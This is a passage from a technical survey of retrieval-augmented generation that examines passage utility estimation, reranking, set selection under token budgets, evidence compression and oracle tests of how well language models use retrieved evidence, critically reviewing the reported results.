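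Estimates of utility are also noisy. Suppose a reader model gets a question right about half the time. Estimating a passage's utility from ten runs with it and ten without gives a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so a passage that raises accuracy by 20 points will often appear to do nothing. Zhang and colleagues set the models to give their most probable output every time. This removes the random variation, but one can't tell from a single answer whether an improvement is robust or lucky.

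Measuring each passage's utility separately also misses passages that are useful only together. For example, each of the two *Parasite* passages may have zero utility on its own to a reader that lacks both facts. Finding such passages requires measuring each one's utility given the others already chosen.

CAR, the reranker developed by Song and colleagues, needs neither a reference answer nor training. It measures how consistent the reader's answers are:

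1. The reader answers the question ten times without passages. CAR groups the answers by meaning and records the share in the largest group.
2. If this share reaches a threshold, CAR leaves the ranking as it is.
3. Otherwise, the reader answers ten more times with each candidate passage, and CAR calculates the change in the share.
4. Passages that raise the share by at least a set margin move to the top, and those that lower it by at least that margin move to the bottom. Within each group, passages keep their original order.

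With ten candidates, the method requires up to 110 generated answers per question, plus the model runs needed to determine which answers mean the same thing. It also cannot distinguish correct answers from consistent mistakes, so a passage that makes the reader model repeat the same wrong answer moves up in the ranking.

Song and colleagues tested CAR on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, applying it to BM25's order and to those of six rerankers. Across the 21 combinations, CAR raised nDCG@5 by an average of 5.5% relative to the original score. Most of the gain came from the yes/no reranker, which improved by 29.9%, while the other six orders improved by about 1.5% on average. Even with CAR, the yes/no reranker scored 0.174, far below plain BM25's 0.302. The three rerankers trained on relevance labels gained 0.1% at most. On HotpotQA, CAR improved only the yes/no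 reranker, perhaps because one passage is rarely enough to answer a multi-hop question.

The effect on answers was small. On 2,728 questions from Natural Questions, the word overlap between the generated and reference answers rose from 14.7 to 15.2 out of 100. These results give little reason to add the extra runs to a system that already has a good trained reranker.

### Whether better judgments of evidence lead to better answers

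A language model can also judge whether a passage contains evidence for an answer, which saves running the reader. Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026) tested whether such judgments improve the decisions that developers base on them in *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*. One model split each passage into claims, and GPT-4.1 graded from 0 to 3 how well these claims supported an answer. Passages graded at least 2 counted as answer-supporting. The grade is a judgment about the text, so it differs from utility, which depends on how the passage affects a particular reader's answer.

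The stricter standard changed which search systems looked best. Ghosh and colleagues scored 10 or 11 systems on each of five benchmarks, first with the original relevance labels, then without credit for relevant passages that did not support an answer. Kendall's tau between the two rankings ranged from 0.38 to 0.75. A tau of 0.38 among ten systems means that 14 of the 45 pairs of systems switched order. The top system changed on four of the five benchmarks.

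However, having fewer labels can itself change how systems rank. When the researchers removed the same number of labels at random, the rankings on four benchmarks changed about as much as they had under the stricter standard. The exception was TREC-COVID, a collection of COVID-19 research papers. There, passages that failed the stricter test had contributed 47.5% of the original score for the embedding retriever Contriever, compared with 13.6% for another retriever, SPLADE. On the other benchmarks, such passages had contributed similar shares of each system's score.

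Ghosh and colleagues then used the judgments to train a cross-encoder reranker. A reranker learns to score good passages above negative examples, and here the negatives included a controlled mix of passages with no support and passages with partial support. On three benchmarks, its nDCG@10 was 0.002 to 0.007 higher than that of a reranker trained on the same number of negatives chosen without regard to support, but all the confidence intervals included zero. Because the two versions differed only in their negatives, the experiment doesn't test a reranker trained on measured utility, such as Uplift-RAG.

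Researchers can also use the judgments to choose a search system. Ghosh and colleagues took 11 systems submitted to TREC's 2025 evaluation of retrieval-augmented generation, used some topics to pick the best system by each standard, and compared the answers on the remaining topics. Gemma 3 27B wrote the answers, and Qwen3 30B and Claude Sonnet 5 judged what share of the essential nuggets each answer fully covered. With the main prompt, choosing by answer support made almost no difference (−0.7 percentage points according to Qwen, +0.2 according to Claude). With a second prompt, which asked for broader coverage of distinct facts, choosing by answer support raised coverage by 5.8 points according to Qwen and 3.2 according to Claude.

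The researchers conclude that the value of the stricter standard depends on how the reader is told to use the evidence. That may be right, but the study covered only 18 topics, and the confidence intervals for the two prompts overlap under both judges. With Qwen as the judge, the interval for the main prompt runs from −6.2 to +5.0 points, so even a fairly large benefit is still possible.

Retrieval scores based on answer support also did not predict answer quality on a new topic. All 60 linear models that Ghosh and colleagues fitted did worse than guessing the average. But models that used only ordinary relevance scores failed too, so this result isn't evidence against answer support in particular.

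The most direct test took a retriever's ranked list, removed passages that GPT-4.1 had judged unsupportive, and replaced them with supportive ones from further down. As a control, the researchers removed similar passages at random and refilled the context from the same list. Two human annotators then judged samples of the passages that only one method had kept. Both found useful evidence in 14 of the 15 passages from the filter. Of the 15 from the control, one annotator found useful evidence in 11 and the other in 12.

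The filter tended to keep better evidence, but the difference was two or three passages out of 15, and most of the passages it rejected were useful. GPT-4.1 seems to have been too strict. The annotators found useful evidence even in more than 70% of 14 passages that GPT-4.1 and two other models had all rejected.

The two judge models gave different results on whether the filter improved the answers. In Qwen's scores, coverage of essential nuggets was 2.9 percentage points higher than in the control (confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2). In Claude's scores for the same answers, coverage was almost unchanged (−0.03 points, interval −1.6 to 1.7). An improvement of about one point would fit both intervals, but the two sets of scores agreed on the direction of the change for only 8 of the 18 topics.

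This is weak evidence against reranking. Both contexts came from lists that a search system had already ranked, and both were mostly useful passages, so the experiment can't show what happens without a reranker or when most candidates are distractors. It does show that a better label for individual passages may add little once the list is good and the reader has room for up to 20 of them. One possible reason, Ghosh and colleagues suggest, is that the filter grades each passage separately, so the ones it keeps may repeat the same facts.

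## Selecting a set of passages and cutting it to size

A system that chooses passages by their individual scores can fill the context with repetition. Suppose it has room for two passages and the question is "Where was *Parasite*'s director born?" Passage A names Bong Joon-ho as the director and has a relevance score of 0.9. Passage A′ repeats A in other words and scores 0.85. Passage B gives Bong's birthplace, Daegu, but doesn't mention the film, so it scores only 0.4. The system picks A and A′, neither of which gives Bong's birthplace. A and B together would answer the question, even though their scores add up to 1.3, compared with 1.75 for A and A′.

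*Complementary Evidence Identification in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021) shows real cases like this one. A BERT-based selector chose the two passages most relevant to the question. Another selector, which also accounted for whether the evidence was sufficient, chose the same first passage but a different second one.

### What a passage adds to the others

To choose a set, a system needs each passage's marginal utility, which is the improvement the passage brings given the passages S already chosen:

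marginal utility of x given S = U(S and x together) − U(S)

U(S) is the score of the answer the reader produces from the set of passages S. For a reader with no prior information about Bong, U is 0 for A alone, B alone, or A with A′, and 1 for A with B. The marginal utility of B is therefore 0 when the set is empty and 1 once it contains A, while that of A′ is 0 in both cases.

Trying every set is rarely feasible, since 100 candidates form about 75 million sets of five. Greedy selection instead builds a single set by adding the passage with the highest marginal gain, recalculating the gains of the others, and repeating until the context is full. Choosing five passages from 100 this way takes 490 evaluations.

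For some scores, the greedy set always reaches at least a fixed fraction of the best set's score. Suppose the score counts the different needed facts in a set. Adding a passage never lowers this score, but as the set grows, each passage adds the same amount or less, because other passages may already contain its facts. This second property, diminishing returns, is called submodularity. *AdaGReS* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1978 result that, for scores with both properties, a greedy set of k passages reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest score that any k passages can reach.

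The proof tracks the gap between the current score and the best score. At any step, adding the whole best set would close this gap. Because of diminishing returns, the separate gains of its k passages add up to at least the gap, so at least one passage would close 1/k of it or more. The greedy choice does at least as well, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best score, which is at most 1/e of it.

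But a high score can still leave a question unanswerable. Suppose a question needs six facts and there is room for two passages. Greedy selection first takes a passage with facts 2 to 5, then one with facts 1 to 3. Together they cover five facts, or 83% of the best possible score, but fact 6 is missing. Selecting the passages with facts 1 to 3 and facts 4 to 6 would have covered all six.

Since a working system can't measure U, it needs a substitute. Peng and colleagues reward similarity to the question and penalise similarity to passages already in the set:

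gain of x = α × similarity(x, question) − β × sum of similarities(x, each chosen passage)

Suppose α is 1 and A has a similarity of 0.95 to A′ and 0.2 to B. Once A is selected, the gain is 0.85 − 0.95β for A′ and 0.4 − 0.2β for B, so B is chosen over A′ only if β is above 0.6. Peng and colleagues calculate β for each question from the length, relevance and similarity of the candidates, aiming for a gain of about zero when the token budget runs out. Adding a passage can lower this score, so the 63% guarantee doesn't directly apply, but they derive an approximate guarantee for candidates that are not too similar.

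But penalising repetition doesn't identify what information is missing. A passage about the film's costume designer, with a relevance of 0.5 and the same similarity to A as B has, would rank above B at any value of β.

Greedy selection can also fail when passages help only in combination. In the film example, neither A nor B has any utility alone. If some third passage raises the reader's chance of guessing the right city from 0 to 5%, greedy selection by measured utility takes that passage first. Adding either A or B then brings no further gain, so the final set leaves the reader with a 5% chance, when A and B together would give 100%. The guarantee doesn't apply because it requires diminishing returns, and here the gain from B grows once A is in the set. Selection by relevance avoids this failure in the film example, but only because A matches the question and is therefore selected first.

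One remedy is to give credit for partial progress. *OptiSet* (2026) prompts a language model to list the information that a question requires, find passages for each requirement, and choose the passages that cover most of them. The film question has two requirements, the director's name and his birthplace. A meets one and B meets the other, so each now adds a visible gain. The number of requirements met also does have diminishing returns. The method works only if the list of requirements is right.

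Other methods learn to judge passages in combination. In *From Ranking to Selection* (2025), a language model reads all the candidates and outputs passage numbers one at a time. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, and the model can stop when the set is sufficient. *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (Song and Lee, 2026) scores whole sets with a model trained to prefer the gold set over versions with a passage added, removed or replaced. Set scores became more useful relative to passage scores as questions needed more steps to reach the evidence. The method was up to 15 times faster than selection pipelines that use a large language model.

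In *Retrieving Complementary Evidence for Multi-Hop RAG with Semantic Gain Graphs*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2026) use a language model to estimate how much relevant new information one passage adds to another, and store these estimates as links in a graph. This computationally demanding step happens before any question arrives. When one does, the search spreads along the links from passages that match the question. The model compares only pairs that an embedding search has found to be similar, so the graph may lack direct links between passages that complement each other but have little in common.

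### Training a reader on sets that are hard but solvable

When a system has to answer a question, the best set is the one that makes the right answer easiest to find. The same set is a poor training example, because a reader that always succeeds has little to learn from it. A set that never leads to a right answer is no better. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reranker*, present BAR-RAG, which trains a selector to find sets between these extremes and then trains the reader on them. One round works as follows:

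1. A retriever fetches 25 passages for a training question.
2. The selector, a language model, proposes eight sets of five passages.
3. The reader answers the question ten times with each set. The share of correct answers, p, is an estimate of how solvable the set is.
4. Each set earns a reward of min(p/0.5, (1 − p)/0.5). Five correct answers out of ten earn 1, eight earn 0.4, and none or all ten earn 0. Smaller terms favour relevant passages and penalise sets that don't contain five.
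5. Training makes the selector more likely to propose sets that earned more than the average of the eight.
6. The selector then stays fixed while the reader trains on the sets it picks. The reader earns rewards for correct answers and for citing about two passages.

Sun and colleagues ran three rounds so the selector could adjust as the reader improved. They then discarded the selector, and for new questions the reader receives the retriever's top five results.

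The estimate of solvability is rough. With ten attempts and a true success rate of 50%, its standard error is about 16 percentage points. A 50% success rate also doesn't prove that the evidence is sufficient. A reader that guesses at random on a yes/no question is right half the time, so a set with no evidence could receive the full reward.

The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers with Qwen2.5 7B as the reader. PopQA asks about less well-known people and things.

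| System | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reader, top five passages | 39.3 | 26.7 | 28.9 | 31.6 |
| Original reader with a reranker | 40.5 | 27.3 | 28.1 | 32.0 |
| Reader fine-tuned on retrieved passages | 42.7 | 32.3 | 32.4 | 35.8 |
| BAR-RAG without selector training | 42.1 | 42.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 |
| Full BAR-RAG | 46.9 | 46.9 | 38.8 | 44.2 |

Most of the improvement doesn't depend on the trained selector. Full BAR-RAG beats the fine-tuned reader by an average of 8.4 points on these three datasets, and 6.4 of those points remain when the reader trains by reinforcement learning on ordinary retrieved passages. Selector training adds 4 to 5 points on Natural Questions and PopQA but lowers the score by 3 points on HotpotQA, the only multi-hop dataset, even though the method is meant to teach readers to combine evidence.

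Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 10.3 points over strong baselines across three reader models and seven datasets. This figure matches the gain over the original readers with plain retrieval. The average gain over the fine-tuned readers was smaller, at 3.8 to 7.3 points depending on the model.

Sun and colleagues' method takes more computation than an ordinary retrieval system only during training, which ran on eight A100 GPUs. Before training the selector, they generate 80 trial answers for each of their 87,925 training questions, about 7 million in total, to filter out questions that are too easy or too hard. Each round of selector training then requires 80 more answers for every remaining question.

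### Choosing spans under a token budget

Greedy selection is harder under a token limit because passages differ in length. A common approach is to add the passage with the highest gain per token, but a short passage can then leave too little room for a more valuable long one. With a 500-token budget, a 10-token passage containing one needed fact has a higher gain per token than a 500-token passage containing 20, but adding the short one leaves no room for the long one. Comparing the finished set with the best single passage and keeping the better one fixes this case. To guarantee 63% of the best score, however, an algorithm also has to try many small starting sets.

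Bala (2026), in *Recall Is Not Enough*, measured how much evidence a tight budget removes. On HotpotQA, even when the top five results included all the gold paragraphs, cutting the text to 160 tokens removed the answer string in 27% of cases, though a minority of these shortened contexts still had the answer in other words. The reader gave exactly the right answer 50% of the time when the string survived and 11% when it didn't.

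Bala then built contexts from short snippets, selecting them greedily by adding whichever one raised a score most per token. The score rewards relevance, coverage of the question's words, similarity to the candidates as a whole, and variety of documents. With a 3-billion-parameter reader, the word overlap between generated and reference answers (F1) was 0.451, compared with 0.400 for adding the most relevant snippets until the token budget ran out. The advantage over that simple method persisted with readers of up to 32 billion parameters.

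But a much simpler rule usually did just as well. It prefers snippets that contain question words not yet covered and that come from documents not yet used. Of 14 comparisons between this rule and the full method, 12 showed no significant difference, and each method did better in one of the other two.

*CURATOR* (Dasgupta, Parikh and Gangadharaiah, 2026) uses a trained model to choose spans of one to three sentences, or single table cells. The model needs all the spans in its input at once because one span can look irrelevant without another, as with the two *Parasite* passages.

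A model that judges each span while reading the full set has to reread the same text for every span. CURATOR instead builds on a model from Perplexity AI that makes many yes/no decisions in a single run. The original model becomes less accurate as the number of decisions grows. It scores a piece of evidence above a distractor about 79% of the time with 8 candidates, but only 68% with 256.

Dasgupta and colleagues therefore trained it on sets of 8 to 128 spans. Evidence and distractors carry equal total weight in the training objective, so the model can't do well by rejecting every span, even when only three of 128 are evidence. After training, the same measure was 91% with 8 candidates and 95% with 256. The system ranks the spans by score and goes down the list, adding each one that still fits the budget.

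The next table shows evidence recall on QAMPARI, a set of questions with many correct answers. The retrieved passages contained only 76% of the annotated evidence to begin with.

| Selector | Recall, 512 tokens | Recall, 2,048 tokens | Seconds per question | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, all spans at once | 27.6% | 57.9% | 0.91 | 11,411 |
| Original model, one span at a time in context | 31.7% | 62.4% | 20.07 | 293,296 |
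| Qwen3 reranker, spans judged alone | 18.7% | 52.3% | 0.69 | 6,664 |
| BGE reranker, spans judged alone | 23.0% | 54.6% | 0.30 | 7,046 |
| CURATOR | 36.6% | 67.8% | 0.93 | 11,411 |

These questions favour CURATOR somewhat, because its training data came partly from QAMPARI and the researchers used overlapping questions to choose the final version. It also did better on three kinds of material absent from its evidence training. The table below gives results at 512 tokens. "Complete" is the share of questions whose selected spans include every annotated piece of evidence.

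| Material | Qwen3 reranker, recall | CURATOR, recall | Qwen3 reranker, complete | CURATOR, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 74.6% | 84.7% | 55.3% | 70.4% |
| Financial reports | 80.6% | 84.5% | 50.6% | 58.3% |
| Legal contracts | 78.5% | 86.7% | 67.6% | 79.8% |

On financial reports, CURATOR keeps over 84% of the evidence on average but all of it for only 58% of questions, so even careful selection often leaves out some of the evidence.

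CURATOR improves answers most when the token budget is small. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, a 120-billion-parameter reader answered 48.7% correctly with 128 tokens chosen by CURATOR, compared with 40.3% for the best alternative. With 512 tokens, the scores were 55.7% and 52.4%, and with 2,048 they were 56.8% and 56.6%. On financial reports, CURATOR's lead also shrank as the budget grew, and it had disappeared by 2,048 tokens.

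CURATOR also doesn't calculate marginal gains. It scores the spans together but doesn't update the scores as it fills the budget, so it can select two spans that state the same fact. Very large pools don't fit into one run, so the system splits them into groups (of up to 200 spans in the fact-checking test), which may separate two spans that make sense only together. A 4.5-billion-parameter model reads about 11,400 tokens to choose 512, which saves money only if the reader is much more expensive per token or if the system will reuse the shorter context several times.

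### Shortening the passages themselves

Extracting whole sentences preserves the original wording, but a sentence, like a passage, can become unclear about who or what it describes when taken out of context ("He was born in Daegu"). Other methods delete individual words or have a language model write a short summary focused on the question.

Compressing passages by deleting words can destroy the evidence. Bala tested LLMLingua-2, a compressor of this kind, with the same snippets and the same 160-token budget as the other methods. The reader's F1 was 0.326, compared with 0.400 for a greedy method that added the most relevant snippets until the budget ran out. The share of contexts that kept the answer string was also 24 percentage points lower with LLMLingua-2.

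A missing qualifier is harder to notice. Suppose a passage says "The drug reduced deaths among patients over 65", and the compressor drops the last four words. The result still reads well, but it makes a claim about everyone. A reader that receives only this version can't detect the change.

*Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives real examples of damaged summaries. One retrieved passage said that Willem Dafoe had won the best actor award for a film, but the summary mentioned the award without his name, which was the answer. Another passage, about the composer Michael Tippett, mentioned that people sometimes ranked him with Benjamin Britten. The summary credited Tippett's opera *The Midsummer Marriage* to Britten.

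Zhao and colleagues thought that extractors make such errors because they don't reason about the passages first. To test this, they fine-tuned two copies of a small model on about 620 examples, one with written reasoning before the extract and one without, and compared them on questions whose passages contained the answer. With reasoning, the share of extracts that kept the answer string was 68% rather than 61% on HotpotQA and 75% rather than 71% on Natural Questions, so a quarter to a third still lost it.

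The full method, EviOmni, improves the extracts with reinforcement learning. The model reasons about the passages, writes an extract, and then answers the question more than once, using different parts of the text each time. In one attempt, it is given only the question and the extract, which tests whether the extract is enough without the passages. The reward depends mainly on the quality of the answers and to a lesser extent on keeping the extract short.

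On Natural Questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter version cut the text to about 1/38 of its length. The reader answered 41.1% of questions exactly right from these extracts and 42.0% from the full passages. On multi-hop questions, the reader did better with the extracts, scoring 20.5% against 19.2% on HotpotQA and 18.0% against 11.8% on MuSiQue.

Some of this improvement probably comes from the extractor answering the question itself. At 1/38 of the original length, five 100-word passages become about 13 words, which leaves room for little more than an answer. The extractor is also instructed to work out how the passages lead to the answer. Counting extraction as selection would therefore credit selection with work the reader would otherwise do.

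EviOmni can also add claims that aren't in the passages. One question was which award the book based on the article "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" had been a finalist for. The extract correctly stated that the passages didn't name the award, but added that such articles commonly receive nominations for awards "like the National Magazine Award". The right answer was the Pulitzer Prize. The guess looks like part of the evidence to a reader that sees only the extract.

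### When selection improves answers

Li and Ouyang (2025), in *How Does Knowledge Selection Help Retrieval Augmented Generation?*, tested the value of selection by simulating a selector. They included each gold sentence with one probability and each distractor sentence with another, and varied both over hundreds of runs. This let them set recall and precision (the share of selected sentences that are gold) almost independently. The table shows F1 on 500 HotpotQA questions for three small models.

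| Sentences given to the reader | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 0.298 | 0.260 |
| All gold and all distractors | 0.780 | 0.545 | 0.151 |
| Gold only | 0.828 | 0.671 | 0.627 |

Removing distractors could gain at most the difference between the last two rows, which is 0.048 for GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models, and 0.476 for Mistral, which did worse with all the sentences than with none. Recall was the best single predictor of answer quality for GPT-4o-mini and Llama, but a measure combining precision and recall was a better predictor for Mistral.

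A selector can raise precision, but it usually removes some of the evidence the retriever found. When recall was already low, removing distractors could make GPT-4o-mini's answers worse. Li and Ouyang conclude that builders whose system has a strong reader should improve the retriever first.

This advice holds when the reader has room for everything. The full HotpotQA context was only about 40 sentences, so selection could only remove text. With a budget of 160 tokens, most of the text must be cut, and selection determines how much of the evidence reaches the reader. That would explain why better selection helped even the 32-billion-parameter reader in Bala's experiment, and why CURATOR helped a 120-billion-parameter reader at 128 tokens but not at 2,048. The simulated selector also made its mistakes at random, whereas a real one is more likely to keep the distractors that look most like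 evidence, so it might do more harm at the same precision.

The benefit of removing distractors also depends on the task. Li and Ouyang repeated the experiment with Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one speaker draws on Wikipedia. Annotators marked only one sentence as gold for each reply, though others were often useful. Removing all the "distractors" raised F1 by only 0.025 to 0.035, and Mistral no longer did worse with the full text than with none.

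To check whether incomplete labels could produce this pattern, the researchers removed one gold sentence per question from the HotpotQA labels. A selector that followed the new labels perfectly then gave GPT-4o-mini worse evidence than it would have had without selection, because the selector dropped a sentence needed to answer the question.

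## Whether models use evidence placed in front of them

When Li and Ouyang gave GPT-4o-mini only the gold sentences, its answers scored 0.828 out of 1. An oracle test like this one gives the model the gold evidence directly, so any remaining errors must come from the model, the annotation or the grading.

An experimenter can attribute a wrong answer to the reader model only after ruling out retrieval and grading errors. The supplied passages must support the answer, not just contain the answer string, and the grader must accept a correct answer in any reasonable wording. The test also needs a closed-book comparison, in which the model answers the same questions without passages. If the model already gets 75% right from memory, a score of 80% with gold evidence is a poor measure of how well it uses the passages.

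### A passage that contains the answer string

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports that four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters did very poorly even when they were given a passage containing the answer. Each model first answered questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA without passages, to separate the questions it knew from those it didn't. The largest, Qwen2.5 7B, knew 18.5%. The models then answered again, either with passages from an embedding retriever or with a passage containing the answer string at the top of the list (the oracle condition). The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

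| Model | Unknown, retrieved passages | Unknown, answer string supplied | Known, retrieved passages | Known, answer string supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.6 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.2 | 12.8 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.0 | 14.6 | 48.8 | 58.4 |

The smallest model scored zero throughout. Even with the answer string supplied, the 7B model answered only 14.6% of the unknown questions and lost 41.6% of the answers it had previously got right. Since 81.5% of the questions were unknown and 18.5% were known, its net gain was about 4 percentage points. Pandey concludes that models of this size are limited by how they use the context, not by retrieval.

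But many of the supplied passages probably didn't support the answer. Pandey's collection held about 2% of English Wikipedia, sampled by article. If only one article answers a question, it had about a 2% chance of being in the collection, yet 75.6% of the questions had a passage with the answer string. Some facts appear in several Wikipedia articles, but that can hardly explain so large a difference. A passage can easily contain "Denmark" without saying that Jutland is there. The embedding retriever also put a passage with the answer string in its top 20 for only 22.9% of questions, as one would expect if most of these passages were about something else.

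Pandey acknowledges that some matches may be incidental, but found that excluding the lowest-scoring 15% of the supplied passages changed the results by at most one point. This test would not reveal the problem if most of the passages matched only incidentally.

Some replies counted as errors may have been correct. Pandey's automatic classifier labelled 61% of the 7B model's failures as irrelevant text and 24% as refusals. In one example, the 3B model replied that it couldn't determine from the context who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. That reply was correct if the passage mentioned Andrew Lloyd Webber without saying he wrote the music.

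Exact matching also lowered the scores. Accepting wordy and partly matching answers would raise the 7B model's score from 14.6% to about 21%. Exact matching also inflates the count of known answers that the model lost when given passages. A question counted as known only if the model had given the exact reference answer without passages, so a longer but correct reply with passages counted as a loss.

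The models were from 2024, and Pandey compressed their weights to 4 bits. An uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B also did worse with retrieval than without it (at most 17.5% compared with 24%), but Pandey didn't give it the passages that contained the answer string.

*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even the 1.5B model can extract an answer from a passage that states it. The model was tested on SQuAD, whose questions annotators wrote from Wikipedia passages. Given a single 50-word excerpt containing the annotated answer, it answered 51.5% of questions exactly right, compared with 10% of the unknown questions in Pandey's test, which used the same strict grading. SQuAD questions are easier because they often share wording with the passage, and the model may have known a few of the answers, but the difference is still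 large for the same model.

Pandey's results with ordinary retrieval are more convincing, and show that mostly unhelpful passages can make a small model fail questions it could answer without them. Telling the 3B model to use the context only if it helped made almost no difference. It scored 12.5% with that instruction, 12% when told to answer from the context, and 19.5% with no passages.

### How much of the benefit a model recovers

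*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) tested each model on the same questions under four conditions: no evidence, only the gold passages (those annotators had marked as supporting the answer), the full set of gold and distractor passages, and three retrieved chunks of text. The table shows F1 on 200 HotpotQA questions, scored with some allowance for formatting differences.

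| Model | No evidence | Gold passages only | Full set | Three retrieved chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.241 | 0.767 | 0.733 | 0.590 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.301 | 0.795 | 0.689 | 0.558 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.291 | 0.791 | 0.668 | 0.561 |

The gold passages raised the scores of these open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 by about 0.5, so the models clearly used evidence that supported the answer. Adding the distractors lowered scores by 0.03 to 0.12. Relying on three chunks from a keyword search lowered them by 0.18 to 0.24, probably because the chunks often lacked one of the needed facts.

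Xia also calculates how much of the gold evidence's benefit survives in a more realistic context:

share recovered = (score in this context − score with no evidence) / (score with gold evidence − score with no evidence)

For Qwen2.5 14B, the measure is 94% with the full set [(0.733 − 0.241) / (0.767 − 0.241)] and 66% with the retrieved chunks. Xia averages the measure over groups of similar questions, which gives 91% and 64%.

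The measure has no useful meaning if gold evidence doesn't improve the score. This happened in 9 or 10 of the 38 HotpotQA groups, depending on the model. All of these groups contained comparison questions, which the models could often answer without any passages. The measure is also unstable when the improvement is small. If a model scores 0.70 without evidence and 0.72 with it, a change of 0.01 in its score with any other context moves the measure by 50 percentage points.

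On Xia's synthetic questions, Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.903 with the gold passages and 0.975 with retrieved chunks, so the gold score is not an upper limit. The chunks can include neighbouring text that the annotators left out, which may help the model.

*MEMARENA* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tests personal assistants on questions about past conversations. It simulates 50 people talking to each other and to their assistants for 15 days. Because the people are invented, a model can't know the answers from training, although it can still guess some of them. In the oracle condition, the model receives the complete conversations that contain the evidence. The next table compares this condition with MemSearch, which searches the stored conversations and had the highest average score among the systems that don't need annotations. The scores are for factual questions and questions that require reasoning across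 conversations.

| Reader | MemSearch | Gold conversations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25.8% | 25.1% | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34.0% | 49.0% | +15.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.7% | 53.5% | +12.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.1% | 58.6% | +17.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.5% | 70.0% | +24.5 |

The largest model gained the most from better evidence on these questions, and the smallest gained nothing. Replacing Qwen3 8B with the 32B version added 4.4 points with MemSearch and 11.4 with the gold conversations, so a stronger reader helped more when the evidence was there.

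For questions that require reasoning across several conversations, both stages failed often. Qwen3 32B answered only 54% of them correctly when given the gold conversations, and none of the alternative retrievers brought any reader above 13%. The grading seems reliable enough to support these comparisons, since the model that judged the answers agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96.7% of sampled right-or-wrong decisions.

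### Oracle tests on models of late 2026

All of these oracle tests used models from 2024 or 2025 with at most 32 billion parameters. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The models answered 1,452 questions about charts, tables and pages with complex layouts from real PDFs, which they received as page images. A language model graded the answers by meaning, with half credit for partly correct ones, and its grades agreed closely with a second model's.

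| Model | Question only | Gold pages | Three retrieved pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1% | 81.2% | 74.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0% | 76.0% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 74.0% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 70.5% | 51.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.1% | 39.1% | 37.1% | 28.2% |

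The three strongest models lost 18 to 20 points even when given the gold pages and another 6 to 8 when a retriever chose the pages, so finding the right page was the smaller problem for them.

But that comparison understates how much retrieval can lower scores. The retriever only had to search the document that contained the answer, whereas a typical system searches a whole collection. The chart questions, a third of the full dataset, also come from single-page excerpts, where the retriever can't miss the page. If they make up the same share of the test questions, the loss on the remaining documents is about 10 points. When Banerjee and colleagues had GPT-5 answer from a whole collection of news articles, it lost more from retrieval than from reading.

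Some of the remaining errors come from reading the images. When Sourati and colleagues added human transcriptions of the tables to the gold pages, accuracy on table questions rose by 13 to 14 points. The pages already contained the same numbers, so the models must have misread some of them or lost track of the rows and columns. A system that works with plain text would avoid some of these errors, but converting the PDF into text could introduce others.

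The table also shows that the share recovered can mislead without the underlying scores. With three retrieved pages, Opus 5.5 gets 89% of the benefit it gets from the gold pages, and Gemma 3 12B gets 92%. Gemma's higher share doesn't mean it uses the pages better, because the gold pages improved its score by only 24 points, compared with 60 for Opus.

### Telling reading failures apart

An answer in an oracle test can be marked wrong for several reasons, which require different fixes. Except for the *Parasite* case, the examples below come from Pandey's experiment.

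| Problem | Example | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores the passage | Asked which country Jutland is in, it describes Jutland as a body of water | Remove the passage and see whether the answer changes |
| It uses only part of the evidence | Asked when *Parasite*'s director was born, it only names him | Ask for each needed fact separately |
| It misreads the evidence | Asked who directed *Schindler's List*, it names Liam Neeson, one of the actors | Supply the same facts in a simpler form |
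| The grader rejects a right answer | The reference is "1889", and the model says that builders constructed the Eiffel Tower between 1887 and 1889 | Grade by meaning |

The Jutland example clearly shows a model ignoring evidence only if the passage said where Jutland is. Otherwise, the experimenter supplied the wrong passage, and the model's error was inventing an answer instead of declining to answer.

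Partial use is harder to detect from the answer alone. Xia asked the models to cite the passages that supported their answers and compared these with the gold passages. With the full set of HotpotQA passages, the overlap (F1) was only 0.58 to 0.69, so the models often left out a needed passage or cited an unnecessary one. Citations are an imperfect measure of use, though, because a model can use a passage without citing it.

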